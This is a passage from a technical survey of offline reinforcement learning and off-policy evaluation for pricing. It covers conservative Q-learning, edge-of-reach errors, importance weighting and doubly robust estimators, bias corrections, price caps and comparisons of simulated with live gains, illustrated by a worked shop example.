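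*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the method's estimate of a policy's value is a lower bound on the true value. Rawat points out that the bound applies to the average over the policy's actions and need not hold for each action.

Rawat also shows that conservative Q-learning can undervalue a good action that is missing from the log. In a small engine-replacement problem, the best decision at high mileage is to replace the engine, which is worth 4.31, but the log contains no example of it. An ordinary method with slight regularisation estimated its value as 0, and conservative Q-learning estimated it as −2.78. Both methods ranked it below keeping the engine.

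### Failure in a perfect simulator

If model error were the only problem, a perfect model would solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true physics simulator and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. This made every penalty based on model uncertainty zero, so all the penalty methods became the same procedure.

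That procedure failed on most of the nine datasets. Its score fell below 20 on five, including a drop from 112.6 to 6.1 on one Hopper dataset, and fell substantially on two more. The scores for the learned model come from MOBILE, a leading method that penalises disagreement among models about the value of the next state. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as the remedy.

| Method | Average score with the learned model | Average score with the true simulator |
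|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 96.7 | 38.5 |
| RAVL | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short simulated runs. Each run starts from a logged state and lasts a fixed number of steps. Some states, which they call edge-of-reach states, can be reached only on the last step. The algorithm never simulates an action from these states, so it never corrects their estimated value, but it still uses that value to judge the steps that led to them.

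Suppose a shop's log contains only weeks that began with at least 60 units in stock, and the algorithm simulates one week at a time. Some runs end with 30 units left, but none starts there, so training never corrects the initial estimate of what 30 units are worth. If that estimate happens to be 2,000, the policy learns to finish the week with 30 units. The error also spreads to other states, because their values depend on this one.

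Good evidence supports this explanation. On one robot, the estimated values grew so large that they would have required rewards of around 100 million per step, while the rewards in the simulated data stayed below 10. The same procedure also failed in a simple two-dimensional task with a perfect model. Correcting the values at edge-of-reach states fixed the failure, although these were only 0.4 per cent of the states used in training.

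RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + *γ* × (the smallest *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′) over all *i*)

where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action the policy would take there. The value functions have had no training at edge-of-reach states, so they disagree most there, and taking the minimum lowers the estimate. Older penalties produced a similar effect by accident, because models also tend to disagree far from the logged states.

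Sims and colleagues also compared methods that use learned models, or no model, on 12 D4RL datasets. Their scores average as follows.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the logged actions | 36.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 61.6 |
| RAMBO | 67.7 |
| MOPO | 70.3 |
| RAVL | 77.3 |
| MOBILE | 80.0 |

These scores are weak evidence that a method can handle a wrong demand curve. Sims and colleagues say that models of the main benchmark robots are highly accurate, so edge-of-reach errors dominate there. A method can score well by correcting those errors and still trust a false sales prediction. The researchers expect other problems to involve both edge-of-reach errors and inaccurate models, and suggest combining RAVL with a penalty for model uncertainty.

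The restocking shop has no edge-of-reach states, because one week's price does not affect the next, so its whole overestimate of 225 comes from errors in the model. With limited stock, either model errors or edge-of-reach states could cause problems. A firm could distinguish between them by training and testing the policy on the same invented market. The simulator would then have no errors, so if the policy still did badly, the training algorithm would be at fault. Edge-of-reach states may also explain why Ni and colleagues found that short simulated runs led to severe overestimates of future value, while much longer runs worked.

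### Repairing the model

All these methods leave the simulator's ignorance in place. RENEW, the 2026 method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, tries to reduce it by asking people which of two simulated runs looks more realistic. It then adjusts the model to give the preferred run a higher probability. If *ℓ*(*A*) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to run *A*, the assumed chance that a person prefers *A* to *B* is

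1/(1 + exp[*ℓ*(*B*) − *ℓ*(*A*)])

RENEW starts more of its runs from states where the members of an ensemble disagree, and picks the actions at random. In mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the runs started from uniformly chosen states. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 answers reduced the model's error by about a third with RENEW but increased it with uniform sampling.

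A program with access to the true rules, rather than a person, gave these answers by selecting whichever run was closer to those rules. Even with answers this reliable, it took about a million of them to build a model from preferences alone that did as well as one built from 1,000 observed transitions. The tests also measured how accurate the models were, not how well policies trained in them performed.

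Pricing is harder to judge by eye than a maze. A manager could reject a simulated week with 90 sales at a price of 40, which would help with the flat rule, but few managers could say whether 60 or 75 sales at a price of 15 was more realistic unless they knew about the competitor charging 14. The restocking shop also has only one state, so choosing states by disagreement would not direct extra questions to the prices that matter.

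### Tests on pricing problems

Khraishi and Okhrati (2022), in *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*, used conservative Q-learning to learn a policy for setting interest rates from about 200,000 approved car-loan applications to an American lender. The learned policy lowered the average rate from 6.8 to 5.9 per cent and, by their main estimate, raised expected profit by about 21 per cent. Its rates differed from the lender's by less than 15 per cent on average. When they almost removed the conservative term, rates moved far from the historical ones and the algorithm failed to learn an effective policy.

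No borrower received these rates, so the gain depends on a fitted model of how borrowers respond. With other response models, the conservative policy's gain ranged from 5 to 24 per cent. The standard alternative fits a logistic response curve and picks the most profitable rate on it, and its results ranged from a 7 per cent loss to a 34 per cent gain. The two policies had nearly the same average gain, about 13 per cent, but the conservative policy's gain varied less with the choice of model.

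Khraishi and Okhrati also generated artificial responses from known models, which let them compare each policy with the best possible one.

| True response model | Lender's rates | Conservative Q-learning | Best rate on a fitted logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 74.5% | 90.7% | 99.8% |
| Logistic, changing over time | 88.1% | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| Different for each customer segment | 57.4% | 86.1% | 83.4% |
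| Neural network | 76.9% | 84.0% | 83.1% |

Fitting the logistic curve was clearly better than conservative Q-learning when the curve was the right shape. Otherwise, conservative Q-learning did slightly better, with much smaller changes to the lender's rates. Even then, the fitted curve did not fail as badly as the shop's line. All the artificial responses came from models fitted to the lender's own data, so they may not include a sudden fall in demand outside the usual rates.

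Rawat's 2026 survey compares seven offline learners in a simulated shop with 30 perishable units, 20 periods and prices from 1 to 10. Demand switches between four levels, and each unit left at the end costs 2. The behaviour policy had a preferred price for each demand level and varied around it, with 15 per cent of its choices spread evenly over all ten prices. Some prices are therefore rare in the log, but none are missing. Each method learned from 500 logged seasons, and Rawat averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

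| Method | How it chooses a price | Share of best possible return |
|---|---|---|
| Return-conditioned learning | Predicts the logged price that would go with a high return | 97.0% |
| Behavioural cloning | Imitates the logged prices | 96.8% |
| Decision Transformer | Conditions on a high return, using a sequence model | 96.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | Lowers the values of poorly supported prices | 92.6% |
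| Batch-constrained Q-learning | Excludes prices that are rare in the log | 92.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning | Trains without using values of unlogged prices | 91.8% |
| Fitted Q-iteration | Has no safeguard | 24.7% |

Fitted Q-iteration failed because it repeatedly took the highest of its own estimates and computed new estimates from them. The version tested omitted a common stabilising technique, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of pessimism. The three methods with safeguards avoided that failure but did worse than plain imitation, because the logged prices were already close to the best.

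Rawat also tested a more random behaviour policy, which drew 90 per cent of its prices evenly from the whole range. No price was then rare enough for batch-constrained Q-learning to exclude, and its score fell to 25.6 per cent. The two methods that condition on a high return fell to 86 per cent. Conservative and implicit Q-learning stayed near 92 per cent, and imitation stayed at 95 per cent or more.

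Conservative Q-learning also needed careful tuning. Rawat tried values of *α* from 0.1 to 5 and used 0.1, because larger values made the policy copy the behaviour policy's price in most states. When Rawat raised the cost of each leftover unit from 2 to 10, every method earned only 48 to 53 per cent of the best possible return.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the behaviour policy charged 10 in 85 per cent of cases, whatever the level of demand. Behavioural cloning, batch-constrained Q-learning, the Decision Transformer and return-conditioned learning all avoided unfamiliar prices by charging a constant price of 10, which meant giving up dynamic pricing. All four earned the same return, 169.27.

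## Can logged data reveal the failure before the policy is used?

Rawat used simulated customers in that experiment and could therefore score every method exactly. A firm with real customers has to estimate a new policy's revenue from its log, which is called offline policy evaluation. The estimate can be good if the policy charges prices that the firm has often charged before. For a price of 15, which the shop has never charged, the standard methods either give no usable answer or repeat the simulator's prediction.

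### Three ways to score a policy

Suppose the log covers *N* weeks. In week *i*, the circumstances were *xᵢ*, the firm charged *aᵢ* and it earned *rᵢ*. The behaviour policy charged price *a* in circumstances *x* with probability *b*(*a* | *x*), and the new policy would charge it with probability *π*(*a* | *x*). A fitted model predicts revenue *R̂*(*x*, *a*).

Model-based evaluation averages the model's predictions over the new policy's choices:

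(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₐ *π*(*a* | *xᵢ*) *R̂*(*xᵢ*, *a*)

When a firm uses its simulator to estimate a policy's revenue, the estimate is reliable only if the simulator predicts demand accurately at the prices the policy charges.

Importance weighting, also called inverse probability weighting, needs no model of demand. It averages logged revenue but gives more weight to weeks whose prices the new policy would choose more often:

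(1/*N*) Σᵢ *wᵢrᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = *π*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / *b*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

The shop followed a fixed schedule that did not depend on demand, so we can treat each of its three prices as having a probability of one third. The shop charged each price for 50 weeks. To evaluate a policy that always charges 12, we give the 50 weeks at that price a weight of 3 and the other 100 weeks a weight of zero. The estimate is 3 × 50 × 1,080 / 150, or 1,080, which is correct.

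The probabilities have to account for everything that affected both price and sales. In the earlier confounded log, the manager charged 8 in quiet weeks and 12 in busy ones. An analyst who knew only that the shop charged each price half the time would estimate revenue of 1,320 a week at a price of 12, but the true figure is 1,080. Pricing software can record the probability of each price it sets, but there is no such record when a manager sets prices by instinct.

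The doubly robust method starts with the model's estimate and uses the weights to correct it:

(1/*N*) Σᵢ { Σₐ *π*(*a* | *xᵢ*) *R̂*(*xᵢ*, *a*) + *wᵢ*[*rᵢ* − *R̂*(*xᵢ*, *aᵢ*)] }

If the log covers the new policy's prices, the estimate converges to the true value as long as either the model or the probabilities are correct. Bastani and colleagues point out that when the probabilities are known and the policy was chosen on separate data, even a very poor model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

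Suppose the shop had charged 15 with 10 per cent probability in each of 150 weeks, and its analyst still used the line 150 − 5*p*. The model predicts revenue of 1,125 at that price, but the weeks at 15 brought in 900 on average. Those weeks each have a weight of 10, their errors average −225, and they make up about a tenth of the log, so the correction averages −225 and the estimate is 900. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 20 units, the standard error is about 95, compared with 234 for importance weighting alone. The doubly robust estimate is steadier because the large weights multiply the model's errors instead of the whole revenue.

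### A price with no logged weeks

The real log has no weeks with a price of 15, so it provides no data for correcting the model at that price. The table gives the estimates for a policy that always charges 15 and for one that charges 12 or 15 with equal probability. Normalised importance weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*.

| Method | Always 15 | 12 or 15, equally likely |
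|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 1,125 | 1,102.50 |
| Importance weighting | 0 | 540 |
| Normalised importance weighting | Undefined (0/0) | 1,080 |
| Doubly robust | 1,125 | 1,102.50 |
| True revenue | 900 | 990 |

For the policy that always charges 15, every weight is zero, so the doubly robust correction is also zero and the method returns the simulator's estimate of 1,125. Knowing the behaviour policy perfectly does not help, because that policy had zero probability of charging 15.

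The estimates for the mixed policy are easier to misread because all four methods return a plausible number. Importance weighting counts every week priced at 15 as if it earned nothing. The normalised version leaves those weeks out and gives the revenue at 12. The doubly robust method combines good evidence about 12 with a guess about 15, and its output does not separate the two.

### Weights that multiply over a season

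With limited stock, one week's price affects what the shop can sell later, so the analyst has to weight whole seasons. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025), which evaluates treatment policies on hospital records, gives the usual formula. The weight of a logged sequence is the product of its ratios at each step:

*w* = [*π*(*a*₁ | *s*₁) / *b*(*a*₁ | *s*₁)] × … × [*π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *b*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)]

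These products quickly become extreme. If three prices are equally likely each week, about one in 1.6 million logged seasons will match a fixed 13-week price plan.

Even a modest change of policy can leave little usable information in the log when seasons are long. Suppose the new policy charges 12 half the time and 8 and 10 a quarter of the time each. Analysts measure the loss by the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which is roughly the number of equally weighted seasons that would be as informative. Each extra week divides it by about 1.125. A log of 1,000 seasons therefore has an effective sample size of about 216 if each season lasts 13 weeks, and about two if it lasts 52.

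Kallus and Zhou (2021), in *Stateful Offline Contextual Policy Evaluation and Learning*, avoid multiplying importance weights across periods for many pricing problems. They assume that stock limits what a shop can sell but does not affect whether a customer wants to buy at a given price. The analyst can then pool customers from every period and stock level, estimate their purchase probabilities with the single-step doubly robust formula, and work backwards through the season as usual.

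Suppose the shop changes its price every week and wants to evaluate charging 12 for two weeks in a row. Its log contains 50 weeks at 12 but no two in a row, so the pooled method has plenty of data, while whole-season weighting has none. The pooled method still cannot evaluate a price that had no chance of appearing in the log, such as 15.

Kallus and Zhou tested the estimators on a simulated seller with four units, ten periods and a choice of two prices. When their logistic model of purchases had the wrong functional form, the model-based estimate stayed biased however many seasons they logged. Importance weighting converged on the true value. The doubly robust estimate converged faster than importance weighting when it used a flexible neural network as its model, but did worse when it used the faulty logistic model. The researchers fitted the behaviour policy with a formula of the correct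 form, an advantage a real firm may not have.

They also examined the case where a seller has charged keener customers more and the model ignores this. The model then overpredicts sales at the high price and underpredicts them at the low one. Under conditions they expect to be common, the resulting errors in the value of future stock push earlier prices in the same wrong direction, so the mistakes do not cancel out over the season.

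### How published studies score their policies

Researchers mostly use the model-based method. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. They used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111, read those papers and kept 55. Of these, 53 estimated the improvement with a model, and 35 of the 53 did so with the same model they had used to choose the policy. The other 18 mostly re-estimated a model of the same family. Revenue management, the field that includes pricing, accounted for 24 of the 53.

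Many papers offered no justification for this. Twenty-five cited the model's accuracy and 19 its stability, while only four fitted the evaluation model to separate data. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the effect of optimisation. The survey covers one journal and does not establish how many of the reported gains were false.

Bastani and colleagues built the refugee simulation mentioned earlier to find out how large a false gain could be. It had 43 American locations and imitated a setting that Bansak and colleagues studied in 2018. Each refugee's chance of finding work depended equally on a personal effect and a location effect, with no interaction between them. Every location was full, so moving one person to a better place meant moving someone else to a worse one, and no placement policy could raise expected employment.

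Each trained model was used to place 1,000 new refugees. The false gains of around 60 per cent came from boosted trees, the method used in the 2018 study, while two other kinds of model predicted smaller gains. Importance weighting was right on average, but with so many locations its estimates varied too much to be useful.

Bootstrapping, which refits the models to random resamples of the training data, did not reduce the false gain from a regularised logistic model. It removed some of the false gain from boosted trees and most of it from a type of random forest, although the same forests had been inaccurate in other versions of the simulation.

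Bastani and colleagues had sent their criticism privately to the 2018 team, who responded with new estimates. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), Bansak, Paulson and colleagues reused the original data, models and proposed placements. The resettlement agency had assigned refugees in a way unrelated to their expected employment, so the team could work out the assignment probabilities from past counts. The employment rate under the actual placements was 33.7 per cent.

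| Method | Estimated gain, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.2 | – |
| Importance weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, with weights based on observed matches at each location | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

Bansak and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer data, different models, estimated probabilities and small locations merged into one. All 30 of their weighted or doubly robust estimates were positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six confidence intervals extended below zero. They conclude that there is no evidence that the winner's curse produced the original gains. They suggest that regularisation may have made their models understate the differences between locations, in which case the true gain could be larger than predicted.

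The new estimates are good evidence that the placements would help, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial overestimate. The estimates are also consistent with the simulation, which shows only that a model can predict a large gain when there is none. Bastani and colleagues say explicitly that it does not prove the real policies ineffective. Bansak and colleagues could check their model because past refugees had gone to the locations that the new policy would use. The shop cannot make the same check because it has no data from weeks when the price was 15.

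### Corrections for noise

Sample splitting evaluates a policy in a second simulator fitted to data from separate weeks. Bastani and colleagues describe a strict version that needs four separate samples: one to fit a model, one to optimise the policy, one to fit a new model and one to evaluate the policy. Even this version removes only the effect of noise, so a second straight line fitted to prices of 8, 10 and 12 would also predict about 1,125 at a price of 15.

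Ito, Yabe and Fujimaki (2018), in *Unbiased Objective Estimation in Predictive Optimization*, make better use of a limited log with a form of cross-validation. They divide the log into *K* parts, fit a model to all but one, and find the best prices under that model. They then score those prices with a second model fitted to the remaining part. They repeat this for each part and average the scores. Because each set of prices comes from less than the full log, the average tends to underestimate how well the final policy performs, often by too much to ignore.

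*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that cross-validation does not, on average, overestimate the value of the best option, whereas taking the highest sample average can. A firm can therefore be more confident in a cross-validated estimate that exceeds its current revenue. However, the proof applies to options that each have their own sample of outcomes, so it does not cover a price of 15, which has no such sample.

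*Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* searches for the price limits that give the highest revenue, as estimated by Ito and colleagues' cross-validation procedure. The search can reintroduce some of the bias, because the chosen limits may score highest partly by chance. The procedure also fits the same form of linear model to each part of the log, so any error in the model's assumed shape of demand remains.

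Ito and colleagues' other method, parameter perturbation, keeps the whole log together. It enlarges the random errors in the fitted parameters by a factor of 1 + *h*, finds the best simulated revenue again, and repeats this many times. If the original best revenue is *v*₀ and the new average is *v*₁, the corrected estimate is

*v*₀ − (*v*₁ − *v*₀)/*h*

Extra noise raises the best simulated revenue just as the original noise did, so the size of the rise indicates how much to subtract.

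They applied this to the Tokyo beer sales that Ito and Fujimaki had used. This time, the fitted model predicted that optimised prices would raise the next day's gross profit by 361 per cent, from 106,348 to 490,502 yen. The correction cut the predicted rise to 17 per cent, which is far more believable, but again nobody tested the prediction by charging those prices. Both methods assume that the parameter estimates are right on average, which requires the demand model to have the correct form.

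The shop's line shows what these corrections miss. Suppose sales at a price of 10 are fixed at 100 and fall by *s* units for each unit increase in price. The highest simulated revenue is then 2,500/*s* + 500 + 25*s*. Its second derivative is 40 when *s* is 5, and with 50 weeks at each price the error in *s* has a variance of 1. The correction for noise is approximately the second derivative times the variance, or 40. The table compares this correction with five-fold cross-validation for logs whose overall fitted line is still 150 − 5*p*.

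| Estimated revenue of the policy | 50 weeks at each price | 200 weeks at each price | Unlimited weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, uncorrected | 1,125 | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Cross-validation, approximate average | 1,080 | 1,114 | 1,125 |
| First-order noise correction | 1,085 | 1,115 | 1,125 |
| True revenue at 15 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

With 50 weeks of data at each price, the corrections remove nearly all of the predicted gain over the 1,080 the shop earns at a price of 12, so its owner might sensibly leave the price alone. With 200 weeks, both corrected estimates support raising the price to 15. More data reduce the noise, so the correction shrinks and the corrected estimate moves further from the truth.

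Iyengar and colleagues offer a formula that subtracts the main part of the bias without solving the optimisation problem again. In a portfolio problem with 40 assets, its estimates were close to true performance, while five-fold cross-validation was too pessimistic. But the formula, like the method of Elmachtoub and colleagues, requires knowing what the chosen decision would have cost on each past occasion. A shop setting a price cannot work this out.

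### Picking the best of several policies

A firm that has trained many policies may only need to rank them, which could be easier than predicting their revenue. In *NeoRL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this on 52 tasks, including robot control, stock trading and a sales-promotion platform that sends discount coupons. They collected the logs with cautious policies that rarely departed from their usual actions, which they had found to be common in real businesses.

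They trained policies with seven methods and a range of settings, then selected one policy per method in each of three ways. The first was to test the candidates in the true environment. The second was fitted Q evaluation, which learns a fixed policy's long-run value from the log through repeated Bellman updates. The third was normalised importance weighting over whole sequences. The table shows the average rank of the selected policies among ten competitors, including the existing policy with its random variation removed. A rank of 1 is best.

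| How the policy was selected | Conservative Q-learning | Imitation of the log | Existing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in the true environment | 2.19 | 5.04 | 4.88 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 4.35 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Normalised importance weighting | 4.60 | 3.77 | 3.69 |

Conservative Q-learning had produced good policies, but the two offline evaluation methods could hardly identify them. A firm that relied on these methods would have done no better on average than one that imitated its logged decisions or kept its existing policy. The methods sometimes gave very different scores to equally bad policies, or similar scores to policies whose real returns were far apart. Qin and colleagues suspect that the narrow logs partly caused these errors.

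More recent work has not solved the problem. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that confidence intervals for estimates of a policy's value from logged data usually depend on modelling assumptions, and give no principled warning when the log is too small, lacks the actions the policy would take or does not fit the model. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), a study of software that chooses questions for students, reports that estimators disagree and the effective sample size drops when a new policy differs greatly from the old one.

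Results are better in online advertising, where the systems that choose ads often do not record the probability of each choice. *Beyond IPS* (2026) trains one reward model with extra weight on the choices that the candidate policies would make, then adds a doubly robust correction. This combination identified the best policy most accurately on production data, and on synthetic data where the candidates overlapped little or moderately with the log. The paper recommends live tests for candidates that make many choices that do not appear in the log. Its rule for deciding when to run a live test relies on large-sample theory, and the researchers have not yet tried it on live traffic.

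### Warning signs in the log and the simulator

None of these methods can estimate revenue at 15, but a firm can still find out how much of a policy's predicted revenue is guesswork. The most direct check is to run the policy in the simulator and calculate the share of decisions in which it charges a price the firm has never charged in similar circumstances. For the shop, that share is 100 per cent. If the firm's past pricing probabilities are known, the average importance weight gives similar information. It should be close to 1, but it is 0.5 for the policy that charges 12 or 15 with equal probability, because the shop has never charged 15.

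This share would also be 100 per cent for a policy that charged 14, the best price, so a high share does not show whether the policy is an improvement or a mistake. The share also misses errors at logged prices, such as those caused by confounding or by ridge regression's treatment of a rare price. When stock is limited, it may be calculated over situations that the simulator predicts but the shop would not face. In the two-week example, the simulator predicted that the shop would start the second week with 60 units, but the shop had 120.

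Effective sample size can reveal that a policy relies on prices that are rare in the logged data. If the shop had charged a price in only 2 of its 150 weeks, the effective sample size for a policy that always charged it would be 2, regardless of the simulator's confidence. But the measure doesn't account for prices that are missing from the data. The mixed policy gives equal weight to the 50 weeks at 12 and zero to the rest, so its effective sample size is 50, the same as for a policy that always charges 12. An analyst should therefore also check the average weight.

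A policy that settles on the highest allowed price also deserves investigation, but this check misses the policies that chose 15 and 19.9, and it can flag a price that is right.

Scoring the same policy under several extrapolation rules tests the simulator's assumptions more directly. The table applies the four earlier rules to the three prices they recommended, with the shop's current price for comparison.

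| Price | Straight line | Exponential | Constant elasticity | Flat | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,080 | 1,085 | 1,096 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| 15 | 1,125 | 1,167 | 1,227 | 1,350 | 900 |
| 19.9 | 1,005 | 1,211 | 1,416 | 1,791 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 888 | 2,014 | 3,600 | 0 |

At a price of 40, predicted revenue ranges from 0 to 3,600, so the analyst can see that the estimate depends almost entirely on the rule. At 19.9, the straight line predicts less revenue than the shop earns now, which is also a reason for caution. But none of the four rules allows for a sudden fall in demand, so they all predict that 15 would earn more than 12, and comparing them does not reveal the one mistake the straight-line simulator made.

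The break-even threshold from earlier, 1,080/*p*, doesn't require choosing a rule. At a price of 15, it is 72 units a week, only 3 fewer than the line predicts. A manager who knows about the competitor charging 14 could judge whether sales are likely to fall short by that much.

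## How far from past prices may a policy go, and how can live tests widen that range?

A firm can prevent the policy from charging prices far from those in its log. Unlike the uncertainty penalties described earlier, this limit needs no estimate of the simulator's error. If the shop caps its price at 13, the policy chooses 13 with all four simulators (the straight line, the exponential curve, the constant-elasticity curve and the flat rule), and the shop earns 1,105. With a cap of 14, it chooses 14, the best price, with all four. Their predictions differ greatly at a price of 40, but a tight cap keeps those differences from affecting the policy's choice.

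The cap is hard to choose. With a cap of 12, the shop gives up 40 a week. With a cap of 16, the line's policy charges 15 and earns 900, while the other three policies charge 16 and earn 640. The shop cannot tell from the log that a cap of 14 is better than a cap of 16.

A pricing policy can improve results by choosing better among past prices. Rawat describes a system that Liu and colleagues ran on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site, from 2018. It set real prices by reinforcement learning without a simulator, starting from the past decisions of pricing staff. One version could choose only from bands within each product's historical price range. In a clearance sale, that version made a profit per visitor on 500 luxury products, while staff who priced 2,000 similar products made a loss.

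### Estimating the limits from the log

*Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* (Inokuma, Ikeda and Takano, August 2025) compares three ways of setting price limits. The quantile method cuts off the extremes of past prices and ignores demand. The bootstrap method finds the best price for each of 100 resamples of the log, then places the limits a chosen number of standard deviations either side of the average of those prices. The cross-validation method, mentioned earlier, searches for the limits with the highest cross-validated revenue.

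They tested the methods on simulated logs of 300 or 1,000 records for 5 or 10 products. Past prices averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the methods could set prices only from 0.5 to 1.1. Random noise was 25, 50 or 75 per cent of typical demand. They scored each method by its true revenue as a share of the most the seller could have earned, averaged over 100 runs.

| | 5 products | 10 products |
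|---|---|---|
| 300 records | Cross-validation kept revenue high in a narrow range, and so did the bootstrap except at 75% noise | Quantiles did worse at 25% noise but better at 50% and 75% |
| 1,000 records | Both estimated limits beat quantiles at every noise level | Both beat quantiles at 25% and 50% noise but were slightly worse at 75% |

Narrowing the quantile limits usually reduced revenue because it excluded the best prices. It raised revenue in the noisy tests with 10 products and 300 records, because the fitted model's recommendations were so unreliable that staying near past prices was better.

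The two estimated methods also differed when the model predicted a product's demand poorly. Cross-validation narrowed that product's range, while the bootstrap widened it because the best price varied more from one resample to the next. The bootstrap therefore gives the policy the widest price ranges on products whose demand the firm understands poorly.

The experiment favours extrapolation because true demand was linear and the researchers fitted linear models. The only errors were noise, which more data removed. For the shop, more data would instead narrow the bootstrap limits until they excluded 14, the best price. With 50 weeks at each price, limits 1.645 standard deviations either side of the average would run from about 12 to 19, and the policy would still charge 15. With 25 times as much data, they would run from about 14.4 to 15.7.

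### Virtual Taobao and the action-norm penalty

A firm can reduce the reward for unusual actions in training instead of forbidding them. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) did this in an early trial of a learned retail simulator on real customers. The policy ranked search results on Taobao, another large Chinese shopping site, and did not set prices. Its action was a list of numbers that controlled the ranking, and its reward was 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

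The researchers first ran a random ranking policy on part of the site's traffic and collected about 400 million records. One neural network learned to generate customers with search requests. A second learned to imitate whether customers then bought, turned the page or left. It learned the customers' behaviour and the site's ranking policy together, so that the simulated customers would respond sensibly when the ranking changed.

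The simulated customers resembled real ones in their mix and purchase rates. Even so, Shi and colleagues found that a powerful training algorithm could easily produce a policy that did well in the simulator and badly on the real site. The simulator was more accurate for policies similar to the historical one, but those policies could bring little improvement.

They assumed that the historical policy would usually be unavailable, so they could not penalise distance from it directly. But most past actions had a small norm, which is the length of the action when treated as a vector. They therefore replaced the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) with

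*r*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *ρ* × max(‖*a*‖ − *μ*, 0))

where ‖*a*‖ is the norm, *μ* is the size at which the penalty starts and *ρ* is its strength. They set *ρ* to 1 and *μ* to 0.01, so an action with a norm of 0.01 kept its full reward and one with a norm of 1.01 kept half.

On the real site, the policy trained with this penalty always led to more sales than the one trained without it. It also beat two policies fitted directly to past purchases. Customers bought something on 10.1 per cent of the pages it ranked, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 per cent for those two, and revenue rose by more than 2 per cent.

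Shi and colleagues trained a policy on one day's data and tested it in simulators built from later data. Its advantage over random ranking shrank with time. A policy trained in a simulator that used simpler imitation lost its advantage faster and was worse than random after a month. Shi and colleagues did not compare a simulated gain with the live one, so the study shows that the penalty helped but not how much of the simulated gain was real.

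The formula may be less suitable for prices. Suppose the shop divides simulated revenue by 1 + *ρ*(*p* − 12) at prices above 12. With the straight line, a *ρ* of about 0.009 leads the policy to choose 14, and anything above 0.028 keeps it at 12. With the flat rule, the policy chooses 40 whenever *ρ* is below one twelfth. At a *ρ* of 0.05, for example, the penalised revenue at 40 is still 1,500. The shop would also need a price cap, because simulated revenue has no ceiling like Taobao's maximum reward of 1 per page, which limited the size of a false gain.

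### Simulated gains beside live ones

Two later projects reported both kinds of gain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023) used conservative Q-learning to tune the system that bids on ad space for Meta's advertisers. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) trained policies that decide how much stock a large online retailer orders. It trained the first in a simulator with a simple model of delivery times and the second in a simulator that also predicted partial deliveries.

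| Policy | Gain in simulation | Gain in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising bids | Above 0.5% | 0.17% and 0.16% |
| Stock orders, simple delivery model | 9.6% | No clear change |
| Stock orders, fuller delivery model | 17.8% | 3.5% and 2.7% |

The live gains are all much smaller than the simulated ones, but model exploitation is only one possible reason. The inventory researchers compared their policies with a textbook rule in simulation and with the retailer's more sophisticated system in the live tests. The bidding researchers used the same base policy for both comparisons, but their simulated campaigns lasted one day and their live tests lasted a week. The simulated bidding figure, from Rawat, was also used to choose the training settings, so it may be inflated by the winner's curse.

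The inventory team also used a live test to check the simulator. The new policy placed different orders from the old one, so the team compared the delivery model's forecast errors under the two policies. They found almost no significant differences, which is direct evidence that the model remained accurate for the new policy's decisions. A pricing firm could compare its sales forecast errors in the same way. But the inventory team assumed that the policy did not affect customer demand, whereas a pricing simulator must above all predict how the policy affects demand.

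*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* also combines a learned model with live tests. The researchers treat their offline ranking of policies as meaningful only within the range the model supports. They found the ranking consistent with live tests at matched cost. After trying one policy on users, they advised against releasing it.

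Other recent work tests policies only in simulation. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) trained hotel-pricing policies in a simulator fitted to 61,619 real bookings. It then changed the simulator's demand and customers' sensitivity to competitors' prices by known amounts. The paper acknowledges that this does not validate the policies in real use.

### Widening the range one step at a time

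The shop could raise its cap from 12 to 13, charge 13 for a few weeks and compare sales with the forecast before going further. At 13 and 14, sales would match the line's forecasts, but at 15 they would average 60 instead of 75.

How long the shop needs to notice depends on how much sales vary. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 10, the number of weeks needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, in a test at the 5 per cent significance level, is

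(1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 15² ≈ 3.5

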